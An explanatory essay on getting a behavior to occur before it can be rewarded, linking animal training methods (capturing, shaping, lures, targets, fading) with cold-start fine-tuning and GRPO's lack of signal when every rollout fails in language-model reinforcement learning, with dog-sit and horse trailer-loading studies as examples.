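# Getting a Behavior to Occur Before It Can Be Rewarded: Lures, Prompts and Cold-Start Demonstrations

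## Why a behavior must occur before it can be rewarded

Animal trainers, therapists who work with young children and developers of language models all use rewards to change behavior. A reward acts on something the learner has already done, so none of them can reward a behavior the learner never shows. The American psychologist B. F. Skinner called this the "problem of the first instance". In a paper now in the B. F. Skinner Foundation's *Cumulative Record*, he asked, "How and why do responses occur before they have been reinforced?"

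Reinforcement is a consequence that makes the behavior it follows more frequent, so a biscuit that leaves a dog's behavior unchanged is not reinforcement. Elsewhere in the B. F. Skinner Foundation edition, Skinner calls reinforcement "a basic principle" and adds that using it well takes a good deal of technical knowledge.

Sometimes a behavior first occurs without any training. Edward Thorndike, a generation before Skinner, shut cats in a latched box. According to Macmillan's textbook section *4.2 Operant Conditioning*, the box set off many responses, but only one of them freed the cat. Freedom and food then made that response more likely the next time. The base rate of a behavior, which behaviorists call the operant level, is how often it occurs before any training. Thorndike's procedure worked because the base rate of the right response was low but well above zero. If the latch had needed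 six moves in a fixed order, the cats would probably not have opened it, and there would have been no correct response to reward.

### Ways to obtain a first instance

Capturing means waiting for the whole behavior to occur unaided and then rewarding it. It suits behaviors that already happen fairly often. Most dogs sit down many times a day, so a patient owner carrying treats can reward each sit as it happens.

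Shaping means rewarding successively closer approximations to the wanted behavior. To get a pigeon to peck a spot on the wall, Skinner first fed it for turning slightly toward the spot, then only for moving toward it, then for positions closer and closer to it, and finally only for touching it with its beak. The peck might have had a base rate of zero at the outset, but shaping still needs a cruder behavior that already occurs and can be rewarded first. In another chapter of the B. F. Skinner Foundation edition, Skinner lists questions for anyone who takes up a new organism, including which responses are available at the beginning of a shaping program.

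The remaining methods evoke the behavior directly. A lure is food or another attractive object that the animal follows into the desired position or movement. A target is an object that the trainer teaches the animal to touch and then uses to guide its movement. The animal must touch the target once before the trainer can reward touching it, but a curious animal will usually do so without help.

Physical guidance means moving the learner's body through the action by hand. *Addressing Prompt Dependency in the Treatment of Challenging Behavior* describes an example. A therapist took away a girl's preferred toys and waited 15 seconds for her to press a button that would get them back. If she did not press it, the therapist gently guided her finger to the button, and she got the toys back for 30 seconds, just as she would have after an unaided press.

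In a demonstration, someone else performs the action for the learner to copy. This was part of Skinner's answer to his question. He wrote that imitation "primes" a behavior by making it occur for the first time, usually when reinforcement is likely to follow. *An analysis of the generalization of pretend play* used demonstration as the first step in a sequence of increasing help. The experimenters modeled an action with an object, such as smelling a flower and putting it in a vase, and said "Copy me". If the learner did not perform the action within three seconds, they helped physically, first partially and then fully. The learner received praise and a preferred item for acting without help, but only praise for acting after help.

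Behavior analysts call such added help a prompt. *Naturalistic Developmental Behavioral Interventions*, an account of treatments for autism, describes the purpose of prompting as supporting behaviors outside the child's current repertoire "so they can occur and be reinforced". *Using Non-Violent Discipline Tools* lists prompts from least to most intrusive: visual, verbal and gestural prompts, then modeling, then partial and full physical prompts. The trainer must later withdraw all of these, a process called fading. Skinner spoke of prompts being "vanished" in *Upon Further Reflection* (B. F. Skinner Foundation, 2020). With language models, "prompt" instead means the text that the model receives as input.

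Even for the same movement, the time needed to get the first instance can depend heavily on the method. *The Operant Conditioning of Human Motor Behavior*, a guide to running conditioning experiments on people, describes two ways to get a person to tap their chin. The experimenter can award points for movements that get gradually closer to a tap, recording the time and points this takes. Or the experimenter can say "You'll get a point every time you tap your chin, like this", and demonstrate the tap. The second method presumably takes seconds, but it requires a learner who understands speech or copies what it sees.

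### Reward and imitation in a language model

A language model produces text one token at a time, where a token is a word or a piece of one. At each step the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the software draws one. Researchers who train models by reward call the model a policy, meaning a probability distribution over what it does next. A rollout is one complete attempt sampled from the policy during training, such as several pages of working followed by an answer to a mathematics problem.

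Reinforcement learning then needs a score for each rollout. In the simplest case, a program compares the final answer with the known one. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the paper in which the company DeepSeek describes training its reasoning models, uses this rule for mathematics, giving 1 for a matching answer and 0 for any other. The training software uses these scores to adjust the model's parameters so that higher-scoring rollouts become more probable. Nobody shows the model a solution, and the program can grade only what the model writes. The relevant base rate is therefore *p*, the probability that a single rollout for a given problem is correct before training starts.

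In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), a developer collects example texts, and the software raises the probability that the model assigns to each token in them. The usual objective, cross-entropy, pushes hardest on tokens to which the model had given a low probability. An example can therefore be a text the model would almost never have written on its own. Reinforcement learning can't reward such a text unless the model happens to produce it, which is why many developers first run a round of SFT on worked solutions.

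The common name for that round is "cold start", which here always means supervised training on example solutions before reinforcement learning. The term has caused some confusion because other papers use it for the problem this training addresses, or for reinforcement learning without it. *STEER* (2023), a paper on rewriting text in a different style, describes a "cold start problem" in which the starting policy's outputs are far from anything the reward favors. It links the term to recommender systems, which have no data on a new user's preferences. *RULE* (2025), which trains models to refuse questions about material they should forget, uses "cold start" for reinforcement learning with no supervised stage before it, and reports that models trained this way refused too rarely. In *Pangu Embedded* (2025), the cold start is the supervised stage, built from tens of thousands of long worked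 solutions. DeepSeek's "cold-start data" are also examples for fine-tuning. The name seems to have shifted from the problem to its remedy. *Beyond Corrected Actions* (2026) calls the supervised stage a "warm start", which would have been a better name.

*Reinforcement Learning Foundations for Deep Research Systems* (2025) surveyed work on models that search and read on the user's behalf, and about half of the papers it tabulated skip the cold start for simplicity. The other half report steadier early training and faster convergence. Those reports come largely from teams that had chosen to use a cold start, so they are weak evidence on whether the other teams lost anything by skipping it.

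### When every attempt fails

Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO, is the method that *On the optimization dynamics of RLVR* (2025) calls the "workhorse" for improving the reasoning of language models. For each problem the software samples a group of rollouts from the current policy and scores them. It then computes an advantage for each rollout, a number that says how much better or worse that rollout did than the rest of its group:

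advantage = (reward − group mean) ÷ group standard deviation

The update raises a rollout's probability if its advantage is positive and lowers it if the advantage is negative, in proportion to the advantage's size. The full objective also limits how far one update can go and often penalizes drift from a reference model. Neither the limit nor the penalty adds information about which answers are right.

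Now suppose that every rollout in the group fails. Every reward is 0, so the mean and standard deviation are also 0, and the advantage would be 0 ÷ 0. Implementations avoid this by adding a tiny constant to the denominator, as *DeShortcut-Align* (2026) explains, which makes the advantage exactly zero for every rollout. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) proves more generally that a group contributes nothing to the update whenever all its rollouts earn the same reward. This includes groups in which every rollout succeeds, though in that case there is less left to learn.

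The advantages in an all-failure group are zero even without the division by the standard deviation, as in the variant that *Max Out GRPO Signal* (2026) uses. Removing the comparison within a group doesn't produce a signal either. The most basic method of this family multiplies each rollout's push by its raw reward, so if all eight rewards are zero, the update is zero.

*Self-Retrospection Distillation* (2026) describes a real group of this kind, eight rollouts on a problem where the model could run code. Four used all 8,192 of their allowed tokens without calling the code interpreter. A fifth ran out after one failed call. The other three kept running code up to the limit of eight turns and settled on a program whose logic was wrong. All eight scored 0, so the model would have learned nothing from them under GRPO, although a human tutor could have given plenty of feedback on the transcripts.

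How often this happens depends on *p* and the size of the group. If the rollouts are independent, all eight in a group fail with probability (1 − *p*)⁸, so the chance of at least one success, known as pass@8, is 1 − (1 − *p*)⁸. The table shows the results for groups of eight and groups of 16, the size DeepSeek used.

| Success rate of one rollout | Groups of 8 with a success | Groups of 16 with a success |
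| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.0001 | 0.08% | 0.16% |
| 0.001 | 0.8% | 1.6% |
| 0.01 | 7.7% | 15% |
| 0.1 | 57% | 81% |
| 0.2 | 83% | 97% |

At a success rate of 0.001, then, about one in 125 groups of eight contains a success to reinforce. At 0.1, more than half do. Larger groups don't help much when the success rate is low, because doubling the group size roughly doubles both the chance of getting a success and the compute needed for sampling. Each of DeepSeek's training steps used 32 problems with 16 rollouts apiece, or 512 rollouts. If every problem had had a success rate of 0.001, about 60% of those steps would have produced no correct answers.

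When only one rollout in a group of eight succeeds, GRPO gives it a lot of weight. The mean reward is 1/8, or 0.125, and the standard deviation is √7/8, about 0.33. The successful rollout's advantage is (1 − 0.125) ÷ 0.33, or about 2.65, and each of the seven failures gets about −0.38. (The standard deviation here is calculated by dividing by eight; software that divides by seven gives advantages of about 2.47 and −0.35.) In general, a correct rollout's advantage is the square root of the ratio of failures to successes, as *Spurious Advantage Hidden in GRPO* (2026) shows, so each success in a group split four and four would get only 1. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) lists this extra weight on lopsided groups as one of GRPO's built-in biases.

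The large weight on a rare success does not come close to making up for its rarity. In a group of eight, the positive advantages add up to about 0.02 on average at a success rate of 0.001, compared with about 3.7 at a rate of 0.5. The weight also goes to whatever produced the right answer. If the checker checks only the final number, a lucky guess after muddled working gets the same advantage of 2.65 as a sound derivation. With one success in 125 groups, it may be a long time before a second success can counteract that.

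*DRIFT* (2026) uses the same arithmetic to set a working rule that at least 80% of groups should contain both a success and a failure, which puts the useful range of success rates at roughly 0.2 to 0.8. Below that range, learning gets gradually slower as the success rate falls. *Max Out GRPO Signal* calls success rates at or near zero the "dead zone". At exactly zero, no amount of sampling yields a signal, and slightly above zero the signal is negligible for any realistic number of samples. The second case is the one that matters for language models, because they give nearly every text some probability, however small. The dead zone is also large in practice. On that paper's set of hard problems, ordinary GRPO solved only about 35% even with 16 attempts at each.

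Evidence from training runs fits the arithmetic, with some caveats. *Wan-R1* (2026) trained a video-generating model to solve mazes. The untrained model almost never produced an exactly correct path in any type of maze, and applying reinforcement learning directly to it gave poor results, so the researchers fine-tuned it on solutions first. *InftyThink+* (2026) trained a model to reason in rounds and carry a summary from each round to the next. Without a cold start, the model seldom wrote a well-formed summary. With everything else held the same, reward climbed steadily in the run that had a cold start, and the paper calls this step critical for stable training. *Train Less, Learn More* (2026) followed two versions of GRPO through training and found that checkpoints with more problems on which every attempt failed performed worse, with a correlation of −0.86. This correlation is weaker evidence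 than it looks, because a poorer model will both fail more problems and score lower, whatever the cause.

### Signals short of full success

The argument so far assumes that the reward is 1 or 0, that the baseline comes from the group, and that one problem is considered by itself. Real training can depart from each of these assumptions.

Training on every problem in a run updates the same parameters, so a model that learns to check its arithmetic on easy problems may also do so on hard ones. A hard problem's success rate may rise from 0.001 in the first week to 0.05 in the third, even if attempts at that problem contributed nothing to the training. A curriculum that starts with easier problems relies on this transfer. *Wan-R1* suggests such a curriculum, using simplified mazes, as a possible replacement for its supervised stage.

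Some methods take the baseline from a learned value estimate. Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), the older method that GRPO simplifies, trains a second model to predict how much reward will follow from any point in a text. If that model predicts 0.3 and the rollout earns 0, the advantage is roughly −0.3, and the update makes the rollout less probable even if every other rollout in the group also failed. So an all-failure group can change a PPO policy. But the update doesn't indicate which untried texts should become more probable. And once the value model has learned from repeated failures to predict zero, the advantages vanish too. DeepSeek's practical objection to value models is that the final reward is hard to predict partway through a long chain of reasoning, because the policy may later revise what it has written.

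Researchers have also patched GRPO itself, and *EP-GRPO* (2026) reviews several of these patches. One detects groups with identical rewards and samples again, and another predicts which problems will produce such groups and skips them. Both use compute more efficiently, but neither makes a correct answer to the hard problem more likely to appear. A third computes a nonzero advantage from the model's uncertainty at each token. This produces an update, but the update contains no information about what a correct answer looks like.

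Partial credit is the most fundamental remedy because it changes what counts as a first instance. If the developer had given a bonus of 0.2 for calling the code interpreter at all in the eight failed rollouts from *Self-Retrospection Distillation*, four rollouts would have earned 0.2 and four would have earned 0. The advantages would then have been +1 and −1, and the next update would have made calls to the interpreter more frequent. This is shaping, like rewarding the pigeon's first turn toward the spot, and it has the same risks. Because GRPO divides by the standard deviation, a bonus of 0.2 has as much effect as a full reward of 1 in any group where the rewards differ only by that bonus, and it would strengthen useless calls along with useful ones.

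Rewards for format are the most common kind of partial credit. DeepSeek rewarded its model for putting its reasoning between designated tags, with the same weight as a correct answer, so a group of eight wrong answers could still teach the model to lay out its work. *Surrogate Signals from Format and Length* (2025) goes further and replaces the known answers with format and length when training models on mathematics problems. Such a reward strengthens the layout directly, but it strengthens correctness only to the extent that the two are correlated. Skinner had to decide when to stop feeding his pigeon for merely turning, but a format reward in GRPO needs no such decision. Once every rollout earns it, it adds the same amount to each score and to the group mean, so it cancels out of the advantage.

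## Luring a dog into a sit

A food lure usually produces a dog's first sit within seconds, while capturing one can take longer than a beginner would expect. In *The click is not the trick*, Gilchrist, Gunter and colleagues (2021) put shelter puppies in a small enclosure and gave each one 25 minutes to sit for one second in the part nearest the trainer. Seven of the 110 puppies already sat on command. Of the other 103, 13 (about one in eight) didn't sit in the right place in time.

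### From a treat to a word

The trainer holds a treat at a standing dog's nose, then moves it slowly up and back over the dog's head. Santa Fe Humane Society's *3 Ways to Teach A Dog* compares the treat to a magnet, which loses its hold if the hand moves too fast and a gap opens between the treat and the nose. The dog tips its head back to keep its nose on the food, and its haunches drop because sitting is the easiest way to keep looking up and behind. If the hand goes too high, the dog tends to jump for the treat.

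When the dog's rump touches the floor, the trainer marks the moment with a click or a short word and lets go of the treat. The marker shows the dog which instant earned the food, which matters most when the food comes late. *Clicker Training Accelerates Learning of Complex Behaviors but Reduces Discriminative Abilities*, a paper on miniature pigs, cites an experiment in which rats learned a discrimination in about 20 trials if a signal filled the delay before food, while rats with a five-second delay and no signal needed a median of 580.

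When a dog is lured into a sit, the treat is already at its mouth, so a marker such as a click has almost no delay to bridge. Gilchrist and colleagues found no advantage for a marker even with a delay of two or three seconds. They rewarded one group of puppies with food alone, one with food and the sound "chee", and one with food and a click, and gradually lengthened the sit they required. The food-only group learned to sit for longer than the "chee" group. The clicker group fell between them and did not differ significantly from either. A beginner luring a first sit probably doesn't need a clicker.

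After a few successes, the trainer makes the same gesture with an empty hand and pays with a treat from the other hand or a pocket. This is the first step in fading the lure. The hand still moves the dog, but the dog no longer sees or smells its payment in advance. In a second experiment, on touching a target, Gilchrist and colleagues made this change in one step: puppies first touched their noses to a palm with food in it, then to the same palm empty. (Nine of 84 never touched the palm even when it held food, so a lure doesn't work on every puppy.)

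The trainer then makes the gesture smaller, from a sweep over the head to a lift of the hand and then a flick of the fingers. Finally, the trainer adds the spoken cue by saying "sit", waiting about a second and then making the small gesture. After enough repetitions the dog starts to sit during the pause, and the trainer can drop the gesture, though some keep it as a hand signal. If the trainer keeps showing the food for weeks, the dog is likely to develop prompt dependence, which here means sitting only when it can see a treat.

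### Sitting or following the hand

Luring works because a hungry dog follows food close to 100% of the time. Sitting in front of a person has only a modest base rate, so the trainer uses the first behavior to produce the second. Pet Professional Guild's *Are Free Shaped Dogs Better Problem Solvers* distinguishes fading, which changes which stimuli control a behavior the animal can already perform, from shaping, which develops a behavior it can't. A dog that has learned to sit on cue already knew how to sit and has learned when sitting will be rewarded.

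A lured dog follows a hand and sits just before it gets the treat, so the reward could strengthen either behavior. If it strengthens following, the dog gets better at tracking hands but learns nothing about sitting. If it strengthens sitting, the dog should sit more often even when there is no hand to follow. We can't tell which is happening from the first few lured trials, because following the hand always ends in a sit and the sit always earns food.

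Fading the gesture shows whether the dog has learned to sit in response to it or is only following the hand. When the gesture has shrunk to a flick of the fingers, a dog that is only following the hand moves its nose an inch and stays standing. The trainer gives the treat only if the dog sits, so it doesn't matter what the dog learned on the first day, provided that the later trials reward only sitting. The gesture must shrink slowly enough for the dog to keep sitting, since otherwise there is nothing to reward.

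A programmer who builds an artificial dog has to decide in advance what a reward will strengthen. *Integrated Learning for Interactive Synthetic Characters* (2002) describes an animated dog, built by Bruce Blumberg and colleagues at the MIT Media Lab, that people could train by clicker methods, including luring. Its movement system is a graph of body poses, with links between poses that can follow one another, so any movement is a path through the graph. When a reward arrives after a lured movement, the learning rule credits the pose the dog has reached or the path its body took to get there, not the act of following the lure. If the path is new, the program can store it as a new action and later attach a cue to it.

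This rule assumes that the trainer cares about what the dog's body did, which is nearly always true in luring. It would be a poor rule for teaching a dog to follow a person's hand around a room, because the goal there is following, and the dog's body takes a different path each time.

Kaplan, Oudeyer and colleagues (2002), in *Robotic clicker training*, adapted the same training tradition to an enhanced AIBO, Sony's four-legged robot dog. Kaplan and Oudeyer's patent (2004), *Training of autonomous robots*, describes the method in detail. They first tried capturing, with a prototype that performed behaviors at random while the trainer waited for the right one and then named it. This took too long when there were many behaviors to name. For example, a robot that picks evenly among 200 behaviors performs each one only once in 200 tries on average.

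Their solution was a form of shaping. The robot's behaviors form a graph, and each behavior has a certain probability of leading to each of the others. When the trainer says "good", the software tries behaviors close to the current one. When the trainer says "Bravo!" or pats the robot's head, the software registers what the robot just did, then listens for a command word to attach to it. *Training of autonomous robots* gives the example of teaching the robot to dig. The trainer says "good" when it sits, "good" again when it lifts a front paw as if to wave, and "Bravo!" when it digs.

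The software then has a problem like the dog's, because the command might refer to digging or to the whole sequence of sitting, waving and digging. It first credits the whole sequence. If the robot performs all three actions on command and the trainer doesn't say "Bravo!", it tries shorter and shorter versions until the trainer rewards one. The animated dog's designers built in an assumption about what to credit, while the robot's designers largely left that to later tests, much as fading does with a real dog.

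The robot's method did not include luring, although the patent proposes adding it to avoid waiting for behaviors to occur spontaneously. Commercial AIBOs already had an interest in red objects that would suit luring, and some owners used it to steer them around. Suppose an owner lifted a red ball over the robot's head, the robot sat, and the owner said "Bravo!" The robot's rule credits whichever programmed behavior prompted the reward. If the robot had switched to its sitting routine, the software would presumably register a sit. If it was still running a routine for tracking the ball, tracking would get the credit, and the command "sit" would make the robot look for a ball. Adding luring would therefore require something like the rule in Blumberg's dog, which assigns credit based on what the body did, regardless of which routine moved it.

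Saksida and Touretzky (1997), in *Application of a model of instrumental conditioning to mobile robot control*, took a third approach with an older wheeled robot called Amelia. They gave it one innate behavior, pursuing objects, and built every trained task as a variation on it. Reward changed the strength or direction of the pursuit. A learner of this kind would develop a sit by modifying how it follows the lure, with no separate sit behavior for the reward to strengthen.

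We can't observe a dog's learning rule directly, but the success of fading limits what it could be. Dogs do learn to sit at a word with no hand in view, so they can't be learning only to follow hands from the lured trials. They might still learn mostly that at first, and then learn most of what they know about sitting from the later trials, which use a tiny gesture and then a word alone.

### Why the word comes before the gesture

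Two well-known findings about learning suggest that saying "sit, sit, sit" while moving the treat is a poor way to teach the word. Beginners often do this, and it seems sensible because the word and the action occur together and food follows.

Ivan Pavlov found that when two new signals appear together before food, the stronger one can gain most of the power to trigger a response, even though the weaker one would have worked well if trained alone. This effect is called overshadowing. To a dog, a piece of chicken moving past its nose is a much stronger signal than the spoken word "sit".

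Blocking is similar, but it depends on what the animal has already learned. The psychologist Leon Kamin demonstrated it in rats in the late 1960s. He first paired a noise with a shock until the rats feared the noise, then presented the noise and a light together before further shocks. The rats showed little fear of the light alone, even though a shock had followed it every time. The noise already predicted the shock, so the light added no new information.

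The psychologists Robert Rescorla and Allan Wagner proposed a simple rule in 1972 that covers both cases. On each trial, the strength of each signal changes by

change = learning rate × (reward received − reward predicted by all the signals present)

The subtraction resembles the one in GRPO's advantage.

Suppose the food has a value of 1, the gesture has a learning rate of 0.4 and the word has a learning rate of 0.1. If both start at zero and always occur together, the first trial raises the gesture to 0.4 and the word to 0.1. Together they now predict 0.5, so the prediction error on the second trial is half as large. The gesture ends up at 0.8 and the word at 0.2, and more trials won't change that, an effect called overshadowing. Now suppose the trainer has already faded the lure, so the gesture starts at 1. If the trainer adds the word at the same instant as the gesture, the error is 0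 because the prediction is already 1. The word stays at zero however often the trainer repeats it, which is called blocking.

The calculation changes if the word comes before the gesture, because nothing else predicts food when the dog hears "sit". The word starts with a value of 0 and the gesture a second later has a value of 1, so predicted reward rises. In Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto's temporal-difference model, that rise produces learning even before the reward arrives. With a learning rate of 0.1 and a gesture that keeps its value, the word would reach about 0.65 after ten trials and continue toward 1. Kehoe, Schreurs and Graham tested a prediction of this kind on rabbits' eyeblinks in 1987. A new signal that came before an established one gained strength despite the earlier training, and the established signal lost some strength.

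This may not fully apply to dogs. Rescorla and Wagner's rule describes signals that predict an outcome whatever the animal does, while "sit" signals when an action will be rewarded. Blocking is also less reliable than textbooks suggest. Maes and colleagues, in *The Elusive Nature of the Blocking Effect* (2016), reported 15 rodent experiments that failed to reproduce it. The practical advice doesn't depend on complete blocking, though. A dog can succeed by watching the hand alone if the word and gesture coincide, but if the word comes first, listening gets it the treat sooner.

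Kaplan and Oudeyer give a trainer's version of the argument. An owner who repeats the command while pushing the dog's rump down makes the dog choose between attending to the word and attending to the movement. The owner also says "sit" several times while the dog is standing, so the dog can't tell what the word refers to. A trainer who says the word before the gesture also says it to a standing dog, but waits to introduce it until the gesture reliably produces a sit, so the dog hears "sit" once and sits within a second or two.

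### The dispute over free shaping

Many trainers refuse to lure and usually use free shaping instead, which is shaping without any lure or prompt. A dog learning to sit this way might earn its first treat for slightly bending its back legs.

The dog trainer Susan Garrett (2018), in *Lurers Anonymous*, concedes that luring looks quick and easy and that almost anyone can do it. Her main objection is that the speed may be an illusion, because a dog that followed a biscuit into a sit may have learned only to follow biscuits. She also argues that luring rewards mental inactivity, since a dog that does nothing gets a lure to help it. Luring also depends on how much the dog wants the food, since a dog that doesn't care for it won't follow and one that cares too much may attend to nothing else. Garrett (2022), in *Food Luring VS Shaping In Dog Training*, explains that she learned luring in the 1980s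 and had success with it in competition before she gave it up.

The summary of that episode on DogsThat, the site that hosts her podcast, also mentions backward conditioning, in which the food comes before the signal that is supposed to predict it. Animals learn such signals poorly. The worry is presumably that a lured dog sees the treat before it hears or does anything. That criticism is fair when the trainer says "sit" with food already at the dog's nose, but it applies much less once the hand is empty and the word comes first.

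Patricia McConnell, an animal behaviorist who writes about dog training, defends lures if the trainer removes them quickly. She has used them for years to teach dogs to sit and lie down and has found nothing more effective. Her main example is a macaw called George, whom she taught to hang by his beak from a hula hoop. She first showed George food in her hand to get him moving toward the hoop. Then she closed her fist and used the hand alone, and she stopped using the hand as soon as he would move without it. She used it again when he had to raise his head. She thinks free shaping would also have worked but taken much longer, and George was free to leave if the rewards came too slowly.

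The argument for luring is about how often the dog does something the trainer can reward. A skilled trainer can choose steps small enough to keep the animal earning rewards, but a beginner may go a minute without finding anything to reward, while the dog gets frustrated or wanders off. However, McConnell's own coach agreed with part of the case against food lures and preferred an empty hand from the start, because the animal then pays more attention to what it is doing and less to the food.

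Free shaping, unlike luring, also seems to teach a dog to experiment. McConnell recommends it for hesitant dogs, which can discover that almost anything they try with a cardboard box earns a treat. A reader of her post replied that her own cautious dog hated it, because he got frustrated whenever he couldn't tell at once what had earned the click. The method may suit some cautious dogs and not others. It makes sense for a trainer who wants a dog to experiment, but there is less reason to use it when the goal is a sit by the end of the week.

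The dispute matters more for elaborate behaviors than for sits. Garrett says that luring cannot teach many complex behaviors, and the AIBO patent describes it as good for simple actions but difficult for sequences or unusual movements. In practice, most people in the dispute probably mix the methods. Pet Professional Guild notes that trainers often use successive approximations while luring a dog to lie down fully, and use prompts while shaping a spin.

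Controlled comparisons of luring with shaping or capturing are scarce. McConnell reports that the behavior analyst Susan Friedman had seen no evidence that free shaping was more effective, but that doesn't show that it wasn't. The clicker study by Gilchrist and colleagues doesn't compare the methods, because within each experiment every group got its first response in the same way. The puppies in the sitting experiment all sat unaided, and those in the palm experiment all started with food in the palm. Comparing the two experiments wouldn't isolate the effect of the method, because the behaviors also differed.

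Stale Cheerios' *Target, lure, or free-shape?*, a set of notes on a 2012 conference lecture by the trainer Kay Laurence, describes her informal comparison of luring, shaping and teaching a dog to touch a target. She taught three border collies to step into a box, go around a cone and walk along a line on the ground. Each dog learned one behavior by each method, and each behavior was taught by a different method to each dog. All nine combinations worked. Shaping seemed better for the box and luring for the line, while the method made no difference for the cone.

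The rotation was sensible, but it left only one dog for each combination of behavior and method. If the dog that learned the box by shaping was simply good at boxes, its result would make shaping look more effective than it was. The dogs also knew Laurence and had a history of shaping, which according to Stale Cheerios helped her fade the lures quickly. The test is decent evidence that an expert can make luring work, and it counts against the claim that lured dogs never learn the behavior. It provides little evidence about which method a novice should choose for an untrained puppy.

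One reader of those notes taught the same dog to stand on a prop twice, first by luring and then by shaping. The shaped version was much more reliable, though it had the benefit of the earlier practice. But she wanted the dog to get onto the prop without being told, and luring is a strange way to teach that because the trainer moves first in every early trial. This isn't a problem for a sit on cue, where the trainer is supposed to move first.

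## Leading a horse into a trailer with a target

Getting a horse into a trailer is harder than getting a dog to sit, because many horses have learned to fight loading. Trailers are narrow and often dark, and people have used whips, winches and cattle prods to force horses into them. An owner who gives up after a horse rears or pulls back has rewarded the fighting.

*Loading the Problem Loader* (Ferguson and Rosales-Ruiz, 2001) reports on five mares that took up to three hours to load. People had forced all five into trailers with whips and ropes, and previous owners had severely beaten two of them, Red and Sammy, during saddle training. None had been in a trailer in the six months before the study.

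The researchers first measured the base rate. In daily five-minute sessions, a trainer led each mare to an open trailer and said "step up" every five seconds while the mare stood facing the entrance. They scored her approach on an eight-step scale. At step 4 her front legs were inside, and at step 8 she stood with all four legs inside long enough for someone to fasten a chain behind her and close the door. In 68 baseline sessions, none of the five mares got past step 4. A trainer who relied on capturing would have had nothing to reward in more than five hours.

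### Teaching the touch

The target was a red cloth pot holder on a string. For two days the trainers paired a clicker with food, 20 to 30 times a day. Then, in an open field, they held the pot holder 30 to 60 centimeters in front of the mare's nose. When she touched it, they clicked and gave her some carrot, apple or vanilla wafer.

The trainers got the first touch by putting the pot holder where a mildly curious horse would bump into it. All five mares learned to touch it in the first session. They responded correctly on about 60% of trials at the start, and all but Sammy were above 80% after the second session. Warier animals can need shaping to touch a target. *A Case Study on the Behavioural Effect of Positive Reinforcement Training* (Jønholt, Bundgaard and colleagues, 2021) describes rewarding hesitant miniature pigs first for looking at a target stick, then for turning toward it, moving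 toward it and finally touching it.

Next the trainers put the pot holder on the ground, in trees and on fence posts, so that the mare had to walk to it. Once she was following it, they added the word "touch" as a cue. She moved on to the trailer only after responding within five seconds on 90% of trials over five sessions. Sessions lasted about 15 minutes, so she had at least 75 minutes of training before she began to practice loading.

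A food lure works without prior training, but a horse must learn to approach a pot holder by getting food for touching it many times. With the pot holder, the food can stay out of sight until after the touch, so the trainer never has to wean the horse off a visible treat. The trainer can also teach the response somewhere calm before using it somewhere difficult. Ferguson and Rosales-Ruiz think this was important for their mares, who learned to approach the pot holder in conditions that gave them little reason to fight.

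The same response can then guide many movements. Keller and Marian Breland, who developed targeting in the 1940s, taught a chicken to peck a black spot and found that they could attach the spot to anything they wanted the chicken to peck. They used this method to get a chicken to play the piano. A lure can also guide many movements in principle, but according to Stale Cheerios, steering an animal as large as a horse with a handful of food is physically awkward. A target is awkward too, because the trainer must manage the target, the clicker and the food at once. In the trailer study, one trainer led the horse and the other did everything else.

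### Moving the target forward

For each mare, the trainers first held the pot holder at the point she had usually reached during baseline. One trainer led her up and said "touch". If she touched it, the other trainer clicked and fed her. They then backed her out, led her away and brought her back for the next trial, with the pot holder about 30 centimeters further in. If she didn't touch it, or backed out too early, the pot holder stayed where it was for the next trial.

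This is shaping, with the criterion for a reward moving toward the front of the trailer. The horse trainer Alexandra Kurland loads horses by free shaping, waiting for each closer approach and marking it with a click. With the pot holder, the trainers could prompt each new step instead of waiting for it. The response they asked for had already succeeded at least 90% of the time in the field. The floor measured 184 centimeters from the entrance to the manger, so about six successful moves would cover it.

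The mares advanced quickly, then stopped with their hind legs still outside. They measured 160 to 182 centimeters from chest to buttocks, not counting the neck, so they could earn the reward by stretching forward to touch the pot holder at the front of the trailer without climbing all the way in. The trainers fixed this by laying a railroad tie behind the trailer, which lengthened the floor by 20 centimeters and was meant to put the target out of reach unless all four legs were in.

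| Mare | Baseline sessions | Progress before the extension | Sessions with an extension |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Red | 10 | Three legs in, occasionally four | 22–26 |
| Penny | 13 | Over half the body in, some full loads | 25–27 |
| Shadow | 13 | Over half the body in, some full loads | 25–27 |
| Sammy | 16 | Slower, but eventually over half the body in and some full loads | 28–31 |
| Fancy | 16 | Over half the body in, sometimes three legs | 30–42 |

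Four of the five mares loaded reliably once the extension was in place. Red did so by her third session with it, her fourteenth session of trailer training. Including the preparation in the field, her training had taken nearly five hours. The trainers taught standing still separately, because a target can bring a horse forward but gives it no reason to stay. They fastened the chain only after the mare had stayed inside for 10 seconds, and closed the door only after another 10 to 15 successful trials.

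Fancy, the longest of the five, could still reach the pot holder with her hind legs outside the trailer after the trainers added a second extension. They removed both extensions and began leading her away if she didn't respond within five seconds of a repeated prompt. She then needed fewer prompts, but the target still wasn't enough to get her through the last step of loading. When they put another horse in the other half of the trailer, Fancy loaded at once, and she kept loading after the other horse was gone. She may have been calmer with company, or she may have been copying the other horse.

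### What the staggered start adds

The study had five horses and no untrained group, so the researchers used a multiple-baseline design, in which training starts at different times for different animals. This helped separate the effect of training from other possible causes, such as the mares getting used to the trailer or the weather improving. Red began trailer training after 10 baseline sessions, Penny and Shadow after 13, and Sammy and Fancy after 16. If familiarity or weather had been responsible, Sammy and Fancy should have improved at about the same time as Red, while they were still in baseline. Instead, each mare went further into the trailer after her own trailer training began. There were only three starting points, a few sessions apart, but a large change followed each one.

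A better relationship with the trainers was probably not enough to get the mares to load. Target training in the field began after the fifth baseline session for every mare, so it apparently overlapped with the later baseline sessions. By then the mares were getting treats from the same two trainers for touching a pot holder, and they still weren't loading.

The horses also stopped fighting, although the trainers did nothing specific to reduce it. Penny, Shadow and Fancy each did some head tossing, turning or freezing in the first four sessions at the trailer and none after that, so the claim in the paper's abstract that this behavior fell to zero immediately is slightly too strong.

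The researchers then changed the conditions. Switching from the left side of the trailer to the right disrupted Red's loading for parts of three sessions, a surprisingly large effect for a shift of less than a meter. After more practice, the mares loaded more than 90% of the time on alternating sides, with a new trainer and in a different trailer.

The researchers said they wanted a horse that walks in when its handler tosses the lead rope over its back and says "step up". But they trained the mares with the word "touch" and a pot holder in the trailer as the target, and they don't describe fading the target. They acknowledge that doing so may take special techniques. Unless the target is faded, an owner would need a second person inside the trailer on every trip.

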